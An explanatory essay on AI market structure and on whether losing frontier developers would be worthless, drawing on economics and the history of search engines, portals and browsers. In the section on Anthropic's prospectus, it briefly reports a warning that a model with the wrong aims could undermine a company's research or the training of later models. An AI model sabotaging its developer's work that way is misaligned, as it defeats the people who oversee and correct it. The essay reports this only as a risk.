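# Would a winner-take-all race to superintelligence leave most AI developers worthless? What search engines, web portals and social networks show

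## What "winner-take-all" and "worthless" mean in this debate

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some investors and developers think that if one company gets there first, shares in the others would be worth close to nothing, because the winner would take nearly the whole market, as Google did in search (the investor Mark Cuban draws that comparison in Pioneers of AI's *Mark Cuban’s investment strategy in the world of AI*). Others expect a few large companies to divide the market, or expect competition to push prices so low that nobody who makes AI models earns much. People disagree partly about AI itself and partly because they use "winner-take-all" and "worthless" in different senses.

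A superintelligence would outperform people at almost everything they do with their minds, as a pocket calculator does at long division. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in an Alignment Forum entry, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition against a rush to build such systems, has a similar threshold. OpenAI's is higher. The Decoder quotes its April 2026 policy paper as describing systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes the paper's subject without the last five words, but they matter a lot to a company in second place. If a superintelligence only has to beat unaided humans, a rival can still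 sell weaker AI to human experts and hope that the two together can compete. Under OpenAI's definition, the superintelligence would beat that combination too.

The market would also be larger than search ever was. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper on the AI industry, Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that if AI could do any cognitive task a human can do, its market would be the entire economy, though they call this scenario speculative.

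Five American companies and a group of Chinese ones are frontier developers, or labs, meaning they train models at or near the best level available. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google's AI unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. According to The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved its AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

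OpenAI and Anthropic own little besides their AI businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns search advertising and YouTube, so its shareholders would still have valuable businesses if Google finished last in the race, unless the winner's AI took those customers too. The same is true of Meta with its social networks and SpaceX with its rockets.

### How a market ends up with one supplier

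In a winner-take-all market, one supplier ends up with nearly all the revenue and profit. *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets*, a 2006 article for managers by Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, gives the example of personal computer operating systems, where Microsoft's Windows took almost everything. In an oligopoly, a few large suppliers share the market and several of them make money. The game console market was an oligopoly in the days of the Wii, when the management magazine strategy+business found a stable market shared by Nintendo, Microsoft and Sony.

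Economies of scale, the fall in average cost as output grows, are one reason markets end up with fewer suppliers. Suppose a newspaper spends $100,000 on reporting and editing an edition, and 50 cents on printing each copy. If it sells 10,000 copies, each costs $10.50 to produce. If it sells a million, each costs 60 cents, which no small paper can match. According to Korinek and Vipra, AI models have a similar cost structure, because a developer pays a large fixed sum to train a model and relatively little to run it afterwards.

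A network effect benefits customers by making a product more useful to each of them as more people use it. For example, each new shop that accepts a credit card makes the card a little more useful to shoppers, and each new shopper who carries it makes it a little more useful to shops.

Once one product is far enough ahead, network effects alone can decide the contest, which economists call tipping. Households buying their first video recorder had to choose between VHS and Sony's Betamax, and they wanted the format with more films. Film companies wanted to release on the format that more households owned. Once VHS was far enough ahead, each group's choice reinforced the other's, and Betamax owners had few new films to watch. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Tipping markets* (2025) places the tipping point where one firm gains a decisive advantage, for example because its user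 base or stock of data has grown large enough. It reserves the term "tipped" for markets where such demand-side forces produced the outcome, and attributes classic monopolies mainly to supply-side causes such as high fixed costs. A challenger with enough money can pay high fixed costs, but it is harder to buy the other people whom customers joined the leading product to reach.

Customers can slow or stop tipping. A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to another supplier; someone who leaves a music service, for example, has to rebuild their playlists. Low switching costs make it easier for rivals to win a leader's customers. Multihoming means using several competing suppliers at once, as households do when they subscribe to both Netflix and Prime Video (Oxera, *Home advantage*, 2020). Belleflamme (2020), in *An introduction to the economics of platform competition*,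 contrasts this with home internet, where people compare the packages and then buy one. Where multihoming is easy, a smaller supplier can win customers who keep using the larger one. Sun and Tse (2007), in *When Does the Winner Take All in Two-Sided Markets?*, found the same in a mathematical model of two competing networks: one network comes to dominate when users tend to join only one, and the more users tend to join both, the likelier both networks are to survive.

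Eisenmann and colleagues argue that a market with network effects is likely to end up with a single platform if using more than one is expensive, the network effects are strong and positive, and few customers care about special features. Online dating does not meet the last condition, since people look for different things in a dating service. Germany's competition authority let two of the country's largest dating agencies merge in 2015, partly because, as Belleflamme reports, many specialised services and dating apps still competed with them. Belleflamme adds that a single winner is also less likely when suppliers are interoperable, meaning that one supplier's customers can deal with another's. Telephones have an enormous network effect, but it gives no phone company an edge, because a customer of any of them can call a customer of any other.

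The DVD passes all three parts of the test, and a single format served the whole market, but no single company won it. The electronics firms foresaw another format war like the one between VHS and Betamax, and avoided it by pooling their technologies in 1995. Sony, Toshiba and Samsung all sold players. So a market with room for only one standard may still have room for several profitable firms if they agree to share it.

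When firms do not agree, they compete over which of them will survive. ProMarket, summarising the Stigler Committee's study of digital markets, describes a shift from competition in the market to competition for the market. Years of heavy losses can then make sense as the price of a chance at a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened with digital platforms in the early 2000s. After a first mover entered, a rush of rivals followed, all hoping to tip the market their way. Losses mounted, and a shake-out left one platform or a handful.

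### What "worthless" can mean

Someone who predicts that the losing AI developers will be worthless may mean that the developers' shares will fall to zero, or that their models, chips and data centres will be of no use to anyone. They may also mean only that the companies will no longer have a leading model, which is a much weaker claim. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that developers keep a place among the best models for their price for only a few months, so in this weaker sense developers often become worthless and then recover.

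Zero shares and useful assets, on the other hand, go together quite easily. Take an invented developer, Company B, which has lost the race. It still has customers who pay it $12 billion a year, and it spends $10 billion a year on serving them. This is what it could sell its property for, set against what it owes:

| Company B owns | $ billion | Company B owes | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips, at resale prices | 30 | Loans secured on the data centres and chips | 30 |
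| Models, software and customer contracts | 10 | Bonds with no security behind them | 20 |
| Cash | 5 | Unpaid bills from suppliers | 5 |
| Total | 45 | Total | 55 |

The business brings in $2 billion a year more than it costs to run, but the 8% interest on its loans and bonds comes to $4 billion a year, so Company B runs out of cash and files for bankruptcy. A buyer takes everything for $45 billion. The secured lenders collect their $30 billion. That leaves $15 billion for the bondholders and suppliers, who are owed a total of $25 billion and, if they rank equally, get 60 cents on the dollar. The shareholders get nothing. The data centres keep running under the new owner, and Company B's customers may not notice any change.

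When an American company goes bankrupt, its common stockholders are ordinarily paid last. *What Corporate Bankruptcy Means for Shareholders*, published by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists the order as secured bondholders, unsecured bondholders, holders of subordinated debt (lenders who have agreed to be paid after others), preferred stockholders and then common stockholders. Suppliers and employees also come before common stockholders, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2015) from the SEC, the country's stock-market regulator. Owners can lose everything even if the company survives. Under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, but according to the SEC the plan that rescues the business often cancels the existing shares, and creditors usually receive the new ones. Preferred stock matters here because venture investors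 in private companies usually hold it, while employees usually hold common stock, so a sale can return some money to the investors and nothing to employees for their shares.

Now suppose Company B had raised its $50 billion by selling shares instead of borrowing. The same $45 billion sale, less the $5 billion it owes suppliers, would leave its shareholders $40 billion, even though its models, customers and place in the race are the same. Whether a loser's shares go to zero therefore depends heavily on how it paid for its attempt to win.

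A scale for judging the losers therefore has to measure what their owners got. It has four outcomes:

- Wiped out: the shareholders get nothing, like those of Company B with its debts.
- Sold for a fraction of its peak value: a buyer pays the shareholders something, but far less than the company was worth at its height. If investors had once valued the debt-free Company B at $150 billion, its $40 billion would belong here.
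- Smaller but valuable: the company carries on without the lead, and its shares are still worth a substantial amount.
- Bought at a gain to its investors: the company loses the lead, or never quite has it, and a buyer pays more for it than its investors put in.

Every company below that lost a lead falls under one of these headings. The outcome can differ between shareholders, since an early backer may profit from a sale that ruins someone who bought at the peak.

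### Whether one firm wins, and whether the losers keep anything

*Nvidia's $5 trillion leap* (Pratap, 2025) attributes to experts the view that once one company or country reaches superintelligence, nobody else can catch up and the others end up with little or nothing. This view combines two claims, that one competitor wins and that the losers keep little or nothing. They need separate evidence because either can be true without the other.

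Microsoft won the personal computer market, but its rival Apple survived. At the time of Microsoft's antitrust trial, Windows held nearly the whole market and, according to Eisenmann and colleagues, had six applications for every one that ran on Apple's Macintosh. Apple still continued to charge a premium for the Macintosh and later built a very lucrative business on the iPod.

RealNetworks, which pioneered software for playing audio and video over the internet, had a harder time. It gave its player away and charged media companies for the server software that sent out the files. Microsoft then included a streaming server, at no extra charge, in an operating system those companies needed anyway. The companies switched, and their audiences followed. By 2003, 42% of North American internet users named Microsoft's player as their main one, against 19% for Real's. Real responded by selling a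 music subscription to consumers, and in 2005 it collected $760 million from Microsoft to settle an antitrust suit. Neither won back the streaming market, but both brought in money that market share doesn't measure.

A company can also do well while far behind the leader. In 2006 American Express had issued 5% as many cards as Visa but still earned high margins, because business travellers valued a card with no preset spending limit.

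Companies can also fail in a market that nobody wins. During the dot-com boom, a group of car makers set up Covisint, an online exchange for buying parts. It stalled because many parts manufacturers expected it to force their prices down and refused to join. Many other business exchanges of the period also stalled for lack of sellers.

Price competition can do the same to a whole industry. When rival products are interchangeable, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. That leaves nothing to repay the fixed cost, which for an AI developer is the cost of training the model. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of November 2024 looked close to this, with the leading labs' prices barely covering their running costs. If this lasted, even the developer with the best model could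 lose its investors' money.

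## Three views: one winner, a few survivors, or little profit for any model maker

Most people who have written about how the AI race will end hedge between one winner, a few survivors and low profits for every model maker, and hardly anyone argues for just one of these outcomes.

### One winner

The argument for a single winner is easiest to follow when the parts that different people contribute stand in order:

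1. Economies of scale give the developer with the most customers the lowest average cost.
2. Customers who can get a superintelligence will stop paying for anything less.
3. AI already does part of the work of building AI. Once it does nearly all of that work, the developer with the best AI will also improve fastest, and its lead will grow.
4. Rivals will then fall further behind however much they spend, and will lose their customers and their investors.
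5. One developer will therefore end up with nearly the whole market, as Google did in search.

On Pioneers of AI, Cuban compared AI to search in the 1990s, when Lycos, Yahoo and others competed and nobody knew whether the market would end with one winner or a top five. Google won, and Cuban put the share of Microsoft's Bing at one or two per cent and DuckDuckGo's at half a per cent. He was more careful about AI, saying that Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few others are spending everything they can "just in case" the market turns out the same way.

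A company can have good reason to spend heavily on the race even if it thinks a single winner unlikely, so huge budgets don't show that companies expect one. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $100 billion. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the market is winner-take-all and, if it is, a 25% chance that it will win and own a business worth $4 trillion. That is a 5% chance of $4 trillion, which has an expected value of $200 billion, twice what it would spend. So the developer spends the money, although it thinks it will probably miss the prize.

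Some of what Cuban said counts against a single winner. He expects "millions of models", because hospitals and research institutes will keep their data private, train their own systems on it, or auction it to the highest bidder. He mentioned OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that has made deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. If he's right, no developer will have all the best data. A superintelligence might work out a great deal from public sources, but it couldn't know the result of an unpublished drug trial unless somebody sold it the result or ran the trial again.

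His own money is mostly invested elsewhere. He was the first investor in Synthesia, which makes AI avatars, and he backs companies that use AI in sport and health. Companies like these generally do better when several model makers compete for their business, so he has no obvious reason to promote the idea of a single winner.

Korinek and Vipra hold a milder version. They think economies of scale and savings from using one model for many products may push the AI market towards concentration, and tipping is one of their two main worries about competition. But a lead can disappear quickly. When they circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, they counted 16 labs with models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. They add that a big enough breakthrough could put one lab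 far ahead again. Both are academics who don't sell AI, and research institutes funded their paper.

People who think AI will break with this pattern usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, meaning AI that does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the decisive step "closing the loop", when AI agents become able to build and train models themselves, so that future versions of Claude continuously improve Claude. The company writes that it hasn't reached this step and that the step isn't inevitable. It reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but code is only one input to research. If the slowest step is waiting for chips to finish an experiment, eight times the code may bring much less than eight times the progress.

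In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read in it a stark version of the argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as closing the loop, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is Mowshowitz's summary, and passages that journalists have quoted from the filing treat AI research by AI mainly as a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Claude produces "a large and growing share of our code" and does more and more of the company's research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine the work or the training of later models.

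A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company now warns that future models may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, though no current model does. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), translates a further admission that Anthropic has in the past failed to notice large speed-ups in its research as they happened. A developer could apparently start pulling ahead of its rivals without noticing.

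If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the claim is that Anthropic loses if its rivals close the loop and it doesn't. That doesn't imply a single winner, because two or three developers could close the loop within months of one another and stay in roughly the same order, only moving faster. To win outright, a developer has to close the loop first and gain enough from the head start that the others never catch up. Anthropic may also choose not to go as fast as it can. According to Hunt, the company says in its amended filing that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human supervision. If a rival accepts less supervision, Anthropic could close the loop first and still lose.

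Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is also a sales document. It offers new shares from the company along with shares from existing holders, and all of these sellers gain if buyers think Anthropic may be the eventual winner. It also contains warnings, but investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Neither the ambitious claims nor the warnings are therefore good evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think a single winner is.

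Some people who don't believe the winner-take-all story at all think Anthropic's share price depends on it. In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber (2026) says the sale makes no sense if Anthropic is just a peer of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. He thinks it makes sense only to a buyer who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, a belief he compares to waiting for the rapture. But investors have valued companies with strong competitors very highly before, including those that rent out computing power.

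### A few survivors

The cloud computing business, which rents computers and storage over the internet, is the main precedent for people who expect an oligopoly. Their case is this:

1. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so only a few companies can try.
2. Demand for AI is large enough to repay several of them.
3. Every extra customer needs more chips and electricity, so the biggest developer's cost advantage shrinks once its rivals are also big.
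4. Developers overtake one another every few months, and customers can use more than one, so no lead lasts long enough to drive the others out.
5. The market will therefore settle with a handful of profitable suppliers, as cloud computing did.

In *Understanding Anthropic* (2026), the financial writer Byrne Hobart argues that AI can support several big companies doing roughly the same thing because, like cloud computing, it needs a great deal of capital. Hobart writes that the most valuable companies used to include several in the same line of business, such as the big oil companies and the three large American carmakers. But many of today's giants each dominate a category, because they have strong scale and network effects and need relatively little capital to grow. In cloud computing, three companies have double-digit market shares.

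A need for capital keeps newcomers out, but it can leave room for more companies when the money pays for capacity that has to grow with demand. A cloud company that doubles its customers has to roughly double its machines, so past a certain size its cost per customer stops falling much, and a rival half as large can charge nearly the same price. A search engine pays once to develop its software and index the web, and can then answer many more queries at little extra cost. AI combines both kinds of cost, since a developer pays once for training but needs chips for every request. The cloud comparison fits better when a developer spends more of its money on running models for customers.

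The one-off cost of training has been growing quickly. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train, that models costing $1 billion were already under way, and that runs of $5–10 billion would follow by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects these figures to argue against them. Costs like these shut out most companies, but a rich newcomer can still get in. Korinek and Vipra found that xAI had a model in the leaderboard's top three within 17 months of its founding.

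The number of developers the market can support depends on these costs and on the market's size. Suppose the world's customters together pay $300 billion a year more than it costs to run the models for them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $80 billion a year in research and training. Three developers can cover their costs, because they need $240 billion between them. A fourth would raise the total to $320 billion, and at least one of the four would lose money. If the cost of staying at the frontier rose to $200 billion and the market stayed the same size, there would be room for only one. But if the market also grew to $3 trillion, there would be room for fifteen. Superintelligence would presumably raise both the cost and the size of the market, so rising training costs alone don't imply a single winner. This calculation assumes that price competition between the developers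 doesn't shrink the $300 billion.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, also considers a winner-take-all market unlikely, because most institutional investors, such as pension funds, will in effect own a slice of all the big AI companies. This might keep several developers funded for longer than their sales alone would. But it is a weak argument against a single winner, because sensible investors would also hold a bit of everything if one company were going to win and nobody could tell which. The article put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in the AI race, largely because Anthropic focused early on business customers. It warned that the lead could be fleeting, particularly since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout.

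Hobart describes a way that AI developers could keep their customers. The heaviest business users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend about 20 times as much a month as business customers who don't use it. Some of what they build with it, such as a trip planner or a tool for sorting email, calls on an AI model every time somebody uses it, so they keep paying after the software is written. A developer in second or third place could survive on such income for some time, provided that customers don't switch their software to a cheaper model.

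The large cloud companies have bet on this outcome. According to Grogan, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google has also invested in it while building the rival Gemini models. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI. Google would have little reason to finance a competitor if it were confident of winning everything itself, though it may just be insuring itself against losing, and it also sells Anthropic computing power. Developers behind the leader have the strongest interest in persuading investors that several companies will survive, because their shares would otherwise look worthless.

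### Little profit for any model maker

Grogan, who wrote in March 2026, thinks the period in which companies could make money by training large general-purpose models is already over. Investors call an advantage that competitors can't easily copy a moat, and Grogan's case is that model makers have none:

1. Each increase in training spending buys a smaller improvement than the one before.
2. Developers train mostly on text from the public internet, which any well-equipped team can collect.
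3. The methods for training good models cheaply are public, and open-weight models match commercial ones on most tasks.
4. Models are therefore becoming interchangeable, and their price is falling towards the cost of running them.
5. The profit will go to companies that own something scarcer, such as customers, data from their own operations, or applications built on top of the models.

The idea dates back to at least May 2023, when an internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" leaked. A Google engineer wrote it after watching volunteers improve LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked, within weeks and for very little money. The engineer concluded that free models would overtake Google's and OpenAI's. By November 2024, several models that were free to download had passed the original GPT-4, but OpenAI had released better models by then, and people kept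 paying for those.

Grogan compares successive OpenAI models to show that returns are diminishing. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 by 20 to 60 percentage points on language tests. GPT-4 then beat GPT-3 by 15 to 20 points on major tests, at well over ten times the cost. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score rose from roughly 70% to 86.4%. But a model that scores 70% can gain at most 30 more points, and GPT-4 cut the share of wrong answers by more than half, from about 30% to 13.6%. A customer who has to check every answer may care more about that drop in errors than about the gain in points.

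The Chinese developer DeepSeek is Grogan's strongest example. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Amodei had forecast training runs costing about a thousand times as much. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes any given word. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek published the method.

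Grogan doesn't mention that the $6 million covers only the final training run of the model underneath R1. It leaves out the chips themselves, the salaries, and all the earlier research and experiments, which a competitor starting from nothing would also have to pay for. The figure shows that copying a known result can be cheap, but not that reaching it first is.

Grogan also points to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI used less computing power for it than it had for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by doing more training afterwards. Grogan concludes that frontier ability no longer requires enormous spending on pre-training. That may be so, but later training also costs money, and models that reason at length before answering cost more to run because they use more chips on every request. The barrier to entry may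 have moved from pre-training to these other parts of the budget.

The leaderboard gives some support to the claim that models are interchangeable. It works like a chess rating: people see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the chance that the higher-rated model wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the gap between the two ratings. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model was 54 points ahead of Anthropic's, which was fourth. According to Korinek and Vipra, that gave OpenAI's model a 57.7% chance of winning a vote, not much better than a coin toss. To somebody who wants help with an email, the two were nearly the same product. The gap might matter far more in a coding job that takes many hours, where a slightly better model finishes and a slightly worse one gets stuck halfway.

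If models are interchangeable, prices fall. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, so the company is directly exposed to falling prices for tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers bill. But if a token's price halves and customers use three times as many, revenue rises by half. Whether profit also rises depends on how fast the cost of producing a token falls. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months after GPT-4 came out, but the price figures alone don't show how much of that cut came out of its margin.

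Grogan separately argues that deals between cloud companies and AI developers helped push valuations so high. A cloud company invests in a developer at a price they negotiate. The developer spends the money on computing power, largely from the same cloud company, which books the payments as revenue. The next investors start from the last valuation and go higher. Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic was worth $60.6 billion on its books by February 2026, a figure based partly on Amazon's own assumptions. These deals may well have inflated valuations, but the cloud company still has to cover the cost of running its machines. If Amazon invests $100 and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's machines, which cost $60 to run, Amazon has $60 less cash than it started with. It comes out ahead only if its shares are eventually worth more than $60, which depends on other customers paying for the models.

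So far other customers have paid. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after Grogan's paper came out. By Hobart's account, it had an operating margin of 8% that quarter, but it returned to a loss in the next. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Grogan expects software companies that build on the models to take the profits, but model developers can build applications too, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. That gives Anthropic the direct contact with customers that Grogan considers valuable.

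In February 2026 the American government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, including fully autonomous weapons. Grogan concludes that governments will prefer open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw a model whose parameters the government already holds. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Grogan's point doesn't depend on who wins, because a government that doesn't want to rely on a single company has a reason to keep a second one in business, or to run a free model itself, even if neither is quite as good.

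According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta could release its Llama models free without undercutting its main business, because it earns its money from advertising on its social networks. Meta had also come late to language models, and in early 2023 it could matter in the market only by giving one away. Companies with other income can push the price of models down for a long time, and developers that sell only models have to compete with them. Cloud companies that run free models for their customers benefit, as do software companies that would otherwise pay a developer for every request.

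The best reply to the commoditisation argument is that a developer can profit by gaining a new advantage every few months, even if none of them lasts. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2.5 billion a month above its running costs until rivals match it, after which competition eliminates the profit. If rivals need six months to catch up, the model earns $15 billion and the developer is $5 billion ahead. If they need three, it earns $7.5 billion and the developer loses $2.5 billion. The developer breaks even at four months. Prices for last year's models can therefore collapse, as Grogan expects, while the developer of this year's model makes plenty of money.

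That reply does not apply to a company that is always second. If one developer gets every six-month lead, its rivals spend $10 billion on each model and earn nothing back, so they drop out and one company is left. If two developers take turns leading, each can make $5 billion from every model it releases, and both survive. If rivals always catch up within three months, every developer loses money, including the leader.

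### Where the views part

| Disputed point | One winner | A few survivors | Little profit for model makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does history show one survivor? | Yes, as in search | It depends on the industry; cloud computing has three large suppliers | The precedent is goods that became interchangeable |
| Does AI have the features that produced a single winner? | Yes, very high fixed costs | Only partly, because each extra customer needs more chips | No, because competitors can copy the methods and the data are public |
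| Does self-improvement change the rules? | Yes, a lead will feed on itself | Not if several developers manage it at about the same time | Not if the gains soon reach everyone |
| Do the losers keep any value? | Very little | The survivors do, even without the lead | The leader may lose money too, while applications and cloud services do well |

The historical answer depends a lot on which market is compared with AI. Search is an awkward precedent for both sides. It had a single winner, as Cuban says, but Google took nearly the whole market even though people could switch search engines whenever they liked. So the ease of switching between AI models protects weaker developers less than it may seem.

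Whether AI resembles search or cloud computing depends partly on three things that can be measured: how much developers spend on training compared with running models, how often customers change supplier, and how long rivals take to match a new model. These can also change. The market that Korinek and Vipra described in 2023 looked very different fourteen months later.

Past markets can't settle how AI that improves itself would affect competition, because no search engine, oil company or cloud provider ever had a product that did its research. Someone could therefore accept everything Hobart says about capital-intensive industries and still expect a single winner. People who expect little profit can answer this argument only if discoveries leak to competitors faster than the leader makes new ones.

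Even a complete winner would want all the computing power it could buy, so a losing developer's data centres might sell for a good price. But the loser's lenders could take all the money, as Company B's creditors did.

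## What became of the early search engines and web portals

Cuban's comparison with search starts from Google winning nearly the whole market, but it leaves out how late Google arrived. AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Infoseek and Yahoo were all on the web by the end of 1995, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin did not found Google until September 1998. Investors could not have backed the eventual winner in the first three years, and none of the early leaders kept the lead. Some of their shareholders lost everything, while others did well. Google caused a smaller share of the losses than its later dominance suggests.

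### Why portals handed search to suppliers

Yahoo began as a directory whose staff sorted websites by hand into subjects. AltaVista, which the computer maker Digital Equipment launched in December 1995, used a program to copy web pages, then searched the copies for the words a visitor typed. The journalist Battelle (2025), in *Is OpenAI Today’s Netscape?*, recalls that Yahoo's directory became the most visited site on the web, but that new sites soon appeared faster than any directory could add them.

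By 1998 most of these companies had turned themselves into portals, home pages that offered news, email, weather, share prices, chat and shopping around a search box. They hoped people would start there every day and stay. Portals made their money from banner advertisements, sold by the thousand showings. At $10 per thousand and one banner per page, a visitor who read ten pages would bring in 10 cents, while one who typed a search, found the right site and left after two pages would bring in 2 cents. On this arithmetic a better search engine brought in less money. It was also expensive, because it needed machines to copy and index the web.

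Portals treated search as a utility and bought it from suppliers. Yahoo used AltaVista, then Inktomi, which supplied search for other websites to offer under their own names, and switched to Google in June 2000. AOL, the largest American internet provider, used Excite and Inktomi before switching to Google in 2002. Microsoft's portal, MSN, relied on Inktomi and others until 2005. By several accounts, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, offered to sell their technology to Excite in 1999 for about $1 million, but Excite declined.

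The portals' managers were acting reasonably, since in 1999 nobody had found a good way to make money from search itself and Google had hardly any revenue. But the Yahoo contract put Google's results, under Google's name, in front of one of the largest audiences on the web. By the time Yahoo switched to its own results in February 2004, many of its visitors had already learned to go to Google directly.

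### How Google won

Google's first advantage was its ranking. Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a site selling car insurance could climb the list by repeating "car insurance" a few hundred times in white letters on a white background. Page and Brin counted links instead, and gave more weight to links from pages that themselves had many good links. Their method, PageRank, gives a page A the score

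PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)],

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is a constant that they usually set at 0.85. Take a university page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links. It passes 0.85 × 10/5 = 1.7 points to each page it links to. A hobby page with a score of 1 and fifty links passes on 0.017, a hundredth as much. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. A cheat could write anything on its own page, but it couldn't easily persuade universities and newspapers to link to it. Battelle describes the link as a signal that everyone else had overlooked, and one that Google could collect without asking anybody's permission.

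Even some of Google's opponents accept that it captured search by making a better tool than AltaVista, HotBot or Lycos. Vaheesan (2026) writes this in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, although the institute he works for filed court briefs supporting the government's case against the company.

Good search results didn't bring in revenue by themselves, and the second step was an advertising auction. The idea came from a rival, GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, which from 1998 let advertisers bid for a place beside a search term and charged them only when somebody clicked. Overture put the highest bidder first. In 2002 Google began to rank advertisements by the bid multiplied by how often people clicked. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 and gets one click per hundred showings, while another bids 60 cents and gets three. A hundred showings would bring in $1.00 from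 the first and up to $1.80 from the second. Google puts the second on top and charges it only the minimum needed to stay there, about 34 cents a click. Google earns slightly more than it would have from the higher bidder, the advertiser pays less than it offered, and users see the advertisement they are more likely to want. Yahoo bought Overture in 2003 but went on ranking by bid alone until 2007.

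Third, Google learned from its users. A search engine that records which results people click, how long they stay and whether they come back can correct misspellings, decide which sites to index and rank better pages higher. More searches therefore produce better results, which attract more searches and more advertising money. This is a network effect, even though the users never deal with one another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which draws on the trial court's findings, by the time the case against Google went to trial, the company received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

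This loop better explains how Google kept its lead than how it gained it. In 1999 AltaVista and Yahoo's suppliers had far more searches to learn from than Google did, but they still lost to it. Usage data protected the leader only once the leader also had the better method and knew how to use the data. Most eventual customers were also not yet online. The world had fewer than 300 million internet users in 1999 and about a billion by 2005, so Google could mainly win people who had no established search habits.

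Google's last step was to pay to be the default search engine. Most people search from the box in their browser or on their phone's home screen, and few ever change which engine it uses. Google's first contract with Apple left Apple free to install other engines too. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the freedom to choose other defaults and still be paid, but Google refused. Makers of Android phones could have Google's app store for free, but had to put Google's search box on the home screen. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for such placements, nearly four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American queries came through places these contracts covered, and another fifth came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users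 had downloaded themselves.

A rival can't simply outbid Google, because Google earns more from the same search. Suppose Google makes $40 a year from one phone owner's searches, and a rival with less data and fewer advertisers makes $20. If Google offers the phone maker $20, it keeps half of what it earns, while the rival would have to hand over everything to match the offer.

### The browser race

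While Google was still a student project, most people in the industry were watching the contest between web browsers. Netscape, a start-up, defined the browser market in 1994 and went public in 1995. Microsoft responded with Internet Explorer, which it built into Windows, and took the lead within a few years. Battelle reports that the venture capitalist Fred Wilson thinks today's contest between chatbots may repeat this pattern. Netscape and Microsoft fought for control of the internet, Wilson argues, but "the most important piece of software was the search engine, not the browser". He compares OpenAI to Netscape and Google to Microsoft, and asks what people are overlooking while they watch those two.

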